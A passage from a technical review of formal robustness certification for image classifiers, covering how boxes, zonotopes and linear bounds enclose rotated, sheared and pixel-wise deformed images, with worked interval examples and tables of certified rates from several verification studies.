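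Training a network for boxes can also make linear bounds less effective. On CIFAR-10, Super-DeepG needed 1,600 pieces to certify 63.1 per cent of images on the network trained for FGV, but only 20 to certify 65 per cent on the network trained with PGD. Yang and colleagues had trained the FGV network on pieces of 0.001 degrees, in which no pixel varies by more than about 0.0009. PGD training changes pixels independently and by larger amounts, which probably makes the network more tolerant of the errors in a 1-degree piece.

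FGV's rate on the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network stayed at 23 per cent when Cohen and colleagues increased the number of pieces from one million to ten million. Loose boxes alone can hardly explain this, because a piece's box shrinks towards a single image as the piece gets shorter, and in exact arithmetic the interval bounds on the network's output narrow with it. Some other cause, perhaps a numerical one, probably keeps the rate down, so 23 per cent is not a limit on what boxes could certify in principle.

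The TinyImageNet results are the hardest to compare across types of image change. At the 56 × 56 pixels that Yang and colleagues use, rotating an image by 5 degrees moves a corner pixel by 3.4 pixels, while scaling it by 2 per cent moves the corner by only 0.8. This larger movement may explain the lower rate for rotations. Each rate in the last table comes from only 100 images, so the 18 per cent for rotations has a sampling error of about 4 points. Even so, this network certified at least as many images as the one trained for FGV, and its accuracy on unchanged images was 59 per cent, compared with 26.

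### Why an exact enclosure may still need splitting

Experiments with shearing can separate the enclosure's error from the error introduced by the network's layers. A horizontal shear shifts each row sideways, so the row's pixel values change linearly until it has moved a whole pixel. In a CIFAR-10 image, a 2 per cent shear moves even the outermost row only about 0.3 pixels. The region of sheared images therefore consists of exactly two line segments that meet at the original image.

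Cohen and colleagues used two pieces for this test, split at the original image, so their linear bounds are exact apart from a small safety margin. They certified 69 of the 72 correctly classified images. The other three are either real failures or cases where the layers lost too much precision.

On TinyImageNet, no row moves by more than about 0.6 pixels, so two segments again enclose the images exactly. Cohen and colleagues nevertheless used 134 pieces. The extra pieces can hardly improve the enclosure, but they narrow each neuron's range, so fewer ranges cross zero. The same effect must account for part of the rise from 86 to 98 certified images on MNIST. The number of pieces required therefore reflects the precision of the whole proof, and it can be far larger than the number needed to enclose the images well.

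### Finer pieces or tighter bounds

Batten and colleagues argue against relying on splitting because each piece needs its own bounds and its own verifier run, while using two lines on each side requires only a few more small linear programs. The extra runs matter for a verifier like VENUS, which can spend many minutes on a single case. Cohen and colleagues shorten each run by using a fast approximate verifier on a graphics processor, which gives slightly looser bounds.

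For MNIST rotations, the evidence favours splitting the range of angles. DeepG certified 86 images and missed 12. Using VENUS certified three of those 12, and adding the extra lines certified another two, while splitting the range into 1-degree pieces certified all 12. Super-DeepG took 0.4 seconds per image with these pieces, compared with the 28.3 seconds that Batten and colleagues report for ten pieces. The times come from different machines, and Batten and colleagues did not use a graphics processor, but this does not affect the difference in certified images.

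Splitting becomes less attractive with each additional parameter. Making the pieces six times shorter takes six times as many for a rotation, but 7,776 times as many if five parameters vary together. Tighter bounds avoid this growth and might be worth the extra computation per run for such combinations, but the experiments don't yet show this. Cohen and colleagues tested at most two parameters at once, and in the two-parameter CIFAR-10 test the extra lines added only 1 percentage point. Batten and colleagues attribute this small gain to the short pieces, on which single lines already fit well.

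### What remains untested for zonotopes

The boxes in these experiments are zonotopes, but most of the tighter enclosures are not, because their bounds are usually not parallel. None of the experiments described here starts from the zonotope that parallel bounds produce. Singh and colleagues compared DeepPoly with the zonotope verifiers AI2 and DeepZ, but only on l-infinity balls.

The results for linear bounds still give a rough idea of how many such zonotopes a proof would need. Making the bounds parallel at most doubles their average gap. In that worst case, offsetting the wider gap takes about 1.4 times as many pieces where a pixel's value changes smoothly, and twice as many at a kink. By this estimate, 85 to 120 zonotopes would enclose rotations of an MNIST digit by up to 30 degrees about as tightly as Super-DeepG's 60 pairs of bounds.

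Zonotopes might not certify as many images, because the verifier also has to propagate them through the network's layers. In the comparison on l-infinity balls, DeepZ, which uses zonotopes, certified 46 per cent of the images on a nine-layer MNIST network with ε = 0.01, while DeepPoly certified 69 per cent. On a large convolutional network trained with DiffAI, DeepZ certified 79 per cent at ε = 0.2 and DeepPoly 78. Zonotopes would therefore have the best chance of matching the results for rotations on networks trained for certification.

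## Displacing each pixel separately

A vector field gives each pixel its own displacement, whereas a translation moves every pixel by the same amount. Each pixel of the deformed image takes its brightness from the point v pixels horizontally and w pixels vertically from its position in the original. Bilinear interpolation gives the brightness of points between pixel centres. Each pixel has its own v and w, so deforming a 784-pixel MNIST digit involves 1,568 parameters.

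Attackers used such fields before verifiers did. In *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*, Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018) searched for fields that make a network assign a chosen wrong label, and succeeded in at least 98.8 per cent of attempts on each of five networks. Their search penalises differences between neighbouring displacements, so the strokes of a digit bend smoothly and people still recognise the digit.

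Ruoss, Baader and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Certification of Spatial Robustness*, gave the first proofs of robustness to vector fields. They let each pixel take its value from any point within a distance δ of its own position. Depending on how they measure distance, these points form a disc of radius δ, a square with sides of 2δ, or a diamond whose corners are δ from the centre.

### Why the region is a box

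In a greyscale image, the points within a pixel's reach form a closed, connected shape. (Ruoss and colleagues exclude displacements that leave the frame, which trims the shape at the border but keeps it connected.) The interpolated brightness varies continuously over this shape, so the pixel's possible values are exactly the interval [l, u], where l and u are the smallest and largest brightness values over the shape.

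If the pixels are displaced independently, every combination of values from their intervals occurs in some deformed image, so the region is a box.

The region depends nonlinearly on two parameters per pixel, yet one zonotope, a box, represents it exactly. Because each pixel is displaced separately, the box depends only on the values each pixel can take, regardless of which displacements produce them. In a translation, all the pixels share one displacement, so the same interpolation formula makes the region curved.

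### Finding each pixel's range

Within one interpolation cell, the brightness is A + Bv + Cw + Dvw. For a fixed v it is linear in w, so its maximum and minimum along any vertical segment occur at the segment's endpoints. The extremes over the part of the cell that the pixel can reach therefore occur on that part's boundary. If the reachable shape is a square, this boundary consists of horizontal and vertical segments. The brightness is linear along each segment, so only the endpoints need checking.

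Suppose a pixel of value 0.4 is at the centre of a patch with rows (0, 0.2, 0.4), (0, 0.4, 1) and (0, 0.2, 0.6), and δ = 0.5. The square of reachable points extends halfway into four cells, which divide it into four smaller squares with nine distinct corners:

| | Half a pixel left | No horizontal movement | Half a pixel right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half a pixel up | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| No vertical movement | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
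| Half a pixel down | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.55 |

The pixel's range is [0.15, 0.7], so its centre is 0.425 and its generator has length 0.275. The maximum is in the middle of a side, where the square crosses from one cell into another. Checking only the four outer corners would give an upper bound of 0.55, which is too low and could lead to a false proof.

The diamond and the disc need extra candidates for the extremes. Along a slanted side of the diamond, the brightness is quadratic and may have a turning point. On an arc of the disc, the extremes are found by solving an equation of degree four. In the example, the diamond gives [0.2, 0.7] and the disc about [0.193, 0.7]. Ruoss and colleagues compute all the intervals of an image in at most 0.02 seconds, even for ImageNet photographs.

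### Colour channels share a displacement

In a colour image, the same displacement determines a pixel's red, green and blue values. Suppose a red pixel, (1, 0, 0), has a green pixel, (0, 1, 0), to its right, and colours do not change vertically. Looking t pixels to the right gives (1 − t, t, 0), so for t between 0 and 1 the colours form a line segment from red to green. The box around this segment also contains black, (0, 0, 0), and yellow, (1, 1, 0), which no displacement to the right produces.

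The pixels are still independent, so the region is a product of one set of colours per pixel. If each set is a line segment, as here, a zonotope with one slanted generator per pixel represents the region exactly. In general the colours form a curved surface, so no zonotope can equal the region.

Ruoss and colleagues tried to measure the error by sampling 10,000 vector fields with δ = 1. The sampled values covered 99.10 per cent of the computed intervals on MNIST, 98.84 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 98.76 per cent on ImageNet. They conclude that the bounds are reasonably tight for colour images too, but the test compares intervals one channel at a time, so it can't detect impossible combinations of channel values, such as the yellow above. Coverage is below 100 per cent even on MNIST, where the box is exact, which suggests that the test mainly measures how thoroughly the samples cover the intervals.

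### Smooth deformations

Displacing each pixel independently by up to one pixel can make an image visibly jagged or even erase a digit. If the digit is a single white vertical stroke one pixel wide and δ = 1, every stroke pixel can take its value from a black neighbour, leaving the image entirely black. Any digit drawn with such thin strokes can turn into the same black image, so no classifier can be robust on two different digits drawn this way.

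Ruoss and colleagues therefore add a smoothness condition, under which the displacements of horizontally or vertically adjacent pixels differ by at most γ in each coordinate. With γ = 0, only translations remain. With γ = 0.25, the stroke can no longer vanish. If its pixels take their values from one pixel to the left, the pixels just right of the stroke must take theirs from at least 0.75 pixels to the left, which gives them a brightness of at least 0.75.

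The condition makes the displacements allowed for one pixel depend on those of its neighbours, so the region is no longer a product of intervals. For example, in a row of pixels whose brightness rises linearly, each pixel's value is linear in its displacement, so the region has the same shape as the set of allowed displacements. For two neighbouring pixels with δ = 0.5 and γ = 0.25, this set is a hexagonal zonotope with generators (0.375, 0.375), (0.125, 0) and (0, 0.125). The first generator moves both pixels together, and each of the others moves one pixel.

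With three pixels in a row, a single zonotope is no longer exact. When the first displacement is at its maximum of 0.5, the second lies between 0.25 and 0.5, and the third is at least the second minus 0.25 and at most 0.5. These limits form a trapezoidal face of the set, which is not centrally symmetric, as every face of a zonotope must be.

For general images, Ruoss and colleagues bound each pixel's brightness from below and above by linear functions of its own v and w. They find these functions with a linear program, as DeepG does, but require the bounds to hold at the candidate points instead of at sampled ones. When the reachable points form a square, the bounds then hold everywhere, because subtracting a linear function from A + Bv + Cw + Dvw leaves an expression of the same form, whose minimum is also at a candidate point. The bounds therefore don't need the correction step that Balunović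 and colleagues use for rotations. For each pair of neighbouring pixels, the verifier then adds the smoothness conditions −γ ≤ v − v′ ≤ γ and −γ ≤ w − w′ ≤ γ.

An example from Ruoss and colleagues shows why both parts are necessary. Two neighbouring pixels x₀ and x₁ range over [0, 0.25] and [0.25, 0.75], with δ = 0.5 and γ = 0.25, and the margin of the correct class is at least x₁ − x₀ − 0.125. The intervals alone give a lower bound of 0.25 − 0.25 − 0.125 = −0.125, so the proof fails. With v₀ and v₁ as the horizontal displacements, the linear bounds are x₀ ≤ 0.125 + 0.25v₀ and x₁ ≥ 0.5 + 0.5v₁. The margin is then at least

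0.25 + 0.5v₁ − 0.25v₀.

If v₀ and v₁ vary independently, the minimum margin is still −0.125. The smoothness condition rules out the worst combination, v₁ = −0.5 and v₀ = 0.5, and raises the minimum to 0.0625, which proves robustness. The hexagonal zonotope gives the same result, because its three generators can lower the margin by at most 0.09375, 0.03125 and 0.0625 respectively.

### Certified rates with and without smoothness

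Ruoss and colleagues tested 100 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 with DeepPoly and with exact mixed-integer programming (MILP), which they limited to five minutes per image. The table gives the certified rates for δ = 0.5 with square neighbourhoods. They trained the PGD network on vector-field attacks and the others with DiffAI.

| Network | Verifier | No smoothness condition | γ = 0.1 | γ = 0.001 |
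|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small, PGD | DeepPoly | 0% | 7% | 35% |
| MNIST, small, PGD | MILP | 76% | 85% | 89% |
| MNIST, small, DiffAI | DeepPoly | 40% | 44% | 44% |
| MNIST, small, DiffAI | MILP | 50% | 69% | 92% |
| CIFAR-10, small, DiffAI | DeepPoly | 20% | 23% | 27% |
| CIFAR-10, small, DiffAI | MILP | 32% | 47% | 53% |

The CIFAR-10 rates are probably percentages of the images that the network classifies correctly. They cannot be percentages of all images for which the correct label was proved, because the rate reaches 71 per cent at δ = 0.3 on a network that is only 42.6 per cent accurate.

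On MNIST without the smoothness condition, the input box is exact, so the difference between 0 and 76 per cent on the PGD network comes entirely from how the layers are handled. On the small DiffAI network, MILP averaged only 1.9 seconds per image, so hardly any attempts can have timed out, and nearly all of the uncertified half must have a real deformation that changes the label. With the smoothness condition set to γ = 0.001, MILP certified 92 per cent of the images, so most of these failures depend on jagged fields.

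The higher rates are for a weaker claim, because the smoothness condition excludes many deformations. With γ = 0.001, the displacements in opposite corners of an MNIST image can differ by at most 0.054 pixels in each direction, so the deformation is almost a translation.

Without the condition, robustness falls quickly as δ grows. On the small MNIST DiffAI network, MILP certified 91 per cent of the images at δ = 0.3, 50 per cent at 0.5, 15 per cent at 0.7 and 5 per cent at 0.9. With discs instead of squares, it certified 74 per cent at 0.5 and 13 per cent at 0.9.

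The smoothness condition also takes extra computation. On a CIFAR-10 network with 108,000 neurons and δ = 0.4, setting γ = 0.1 raised DeepPoly's certified rate from 72 to 76 per cent but increased the average time per image from 77 to 394 seconds.

### When to certify more than translations

The box for square neighbourhoods contains every translation of up to δ along each axis. Apart from effects at the border, it is also the smallest box that does so, because each pixel can take its value from the same set of points whether the pixels move together or independently. A verifier that encloses translations in a box therefore has to prove robustness to independent displacements as well.

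Balunović and colleagues certified no images with the boxes they computed, even for translations of up to 0.25 pixels. In the experiments of Ruoss and colleagues, DeepPoly certified between 51 and 90 per cent of MNIST images at δ = 0.3, even though the smallest box is larger there. The networks differ, but the step-by-step interval calculation may explain part of the earlier failure.

Certifying the larger set is useful when the deformation has no simple formula, such as a wobble in handwriting, or when one proof should cover several kinds of change. For an MNIST digit with a black border, a proof for δ = 0.5 covers rotations of up to 2 degrees, scaling by up to 3 per cent, and any combination that moves no pixel's lookup point by more than half a pixel along either axis. As with independent brightening, however, a proof may fail only because the set includes unrealistic images.

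For larger rotations, Ruoss and colleagues recommend the specialised methods because, they say, rotations require a large δ far from the centre and a large γ due to a singularity at the centre. They are right about δ, since a rotation of 10 degrees moves the corner of an MNIST image by 3.3 pixels. But there is no singularity, because the displacements of neighbouring pixels differ by at most sin θ in each coordinate everywhere in the image, or 0.17 for 10 degrees.

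### Later certificates for deformations

*DeformRS* (Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues, 2021) uses randomized smoothing over random vector fields to certify classifiers against fields that displace each pixel separately. The guarantee holds for every field whose l2 norm, taken over the displacements of all pixels, is within a given radius. At a radius of 2 pixels, 90 per cent of MNIST images and 60 per cent of CIFAR-10 images were certified. Translating an MNIST image by t pixels moves all 784 of its pixels and gives the field a norm of 28t, so the largest translation within this radius is about 0.07 pixels. A single pixel can move by 2 pixels if the others stay still.

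Alfarra and colleagues also build smooth displacement fields from a few waves to cover larger deformations, using eight coefficients in their experiments. Neighbouring pixels then move together without a separate smoothness condition.

Camera motion also displaces each pixel differently but depends on few parameters. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) certifies networks against changes in how a flat object, such as a road sign, looks when the camera shifts or turns. The method bounds each pixel by functions that are piecewise linear in the camera's movement. On MNIST, it certified 76 per cent of images for sideways turns of up to 1 degree, 25 per cent for 5 degrees and none for 10 degrees. For a network that detects whether a runway is visible, it certified 16 per cent of images for movements of 10 cm and 1 per cent for rotations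 of 1 degree.

A similar interpolation problem arises in networks with a layer that samples an image at positions the network computes. *STR-Cert* (2024) bounds the output of such a layer in a text-recognition system. It bounds each interpolation weight above and below by linear functions of the uncertain coordinate, then combines these bounds with those on the pixel values.

In *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations*, Niazi, Anani and colleagues (2026) do not choose a transformation in advance. They find the 500 training images most similar to the input and certify an ellipsoid that is longest in the directions in which those images vary most. For a network that detects smiles, this raised certified accuracy from 45 to 92 per cent at the same noise setting, although the setting scales the two certified regions differently. The ellipsoid represents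 changes as straight lines in the space of images, so unlike a vector field it cannot represent the curved path of a moving edge.
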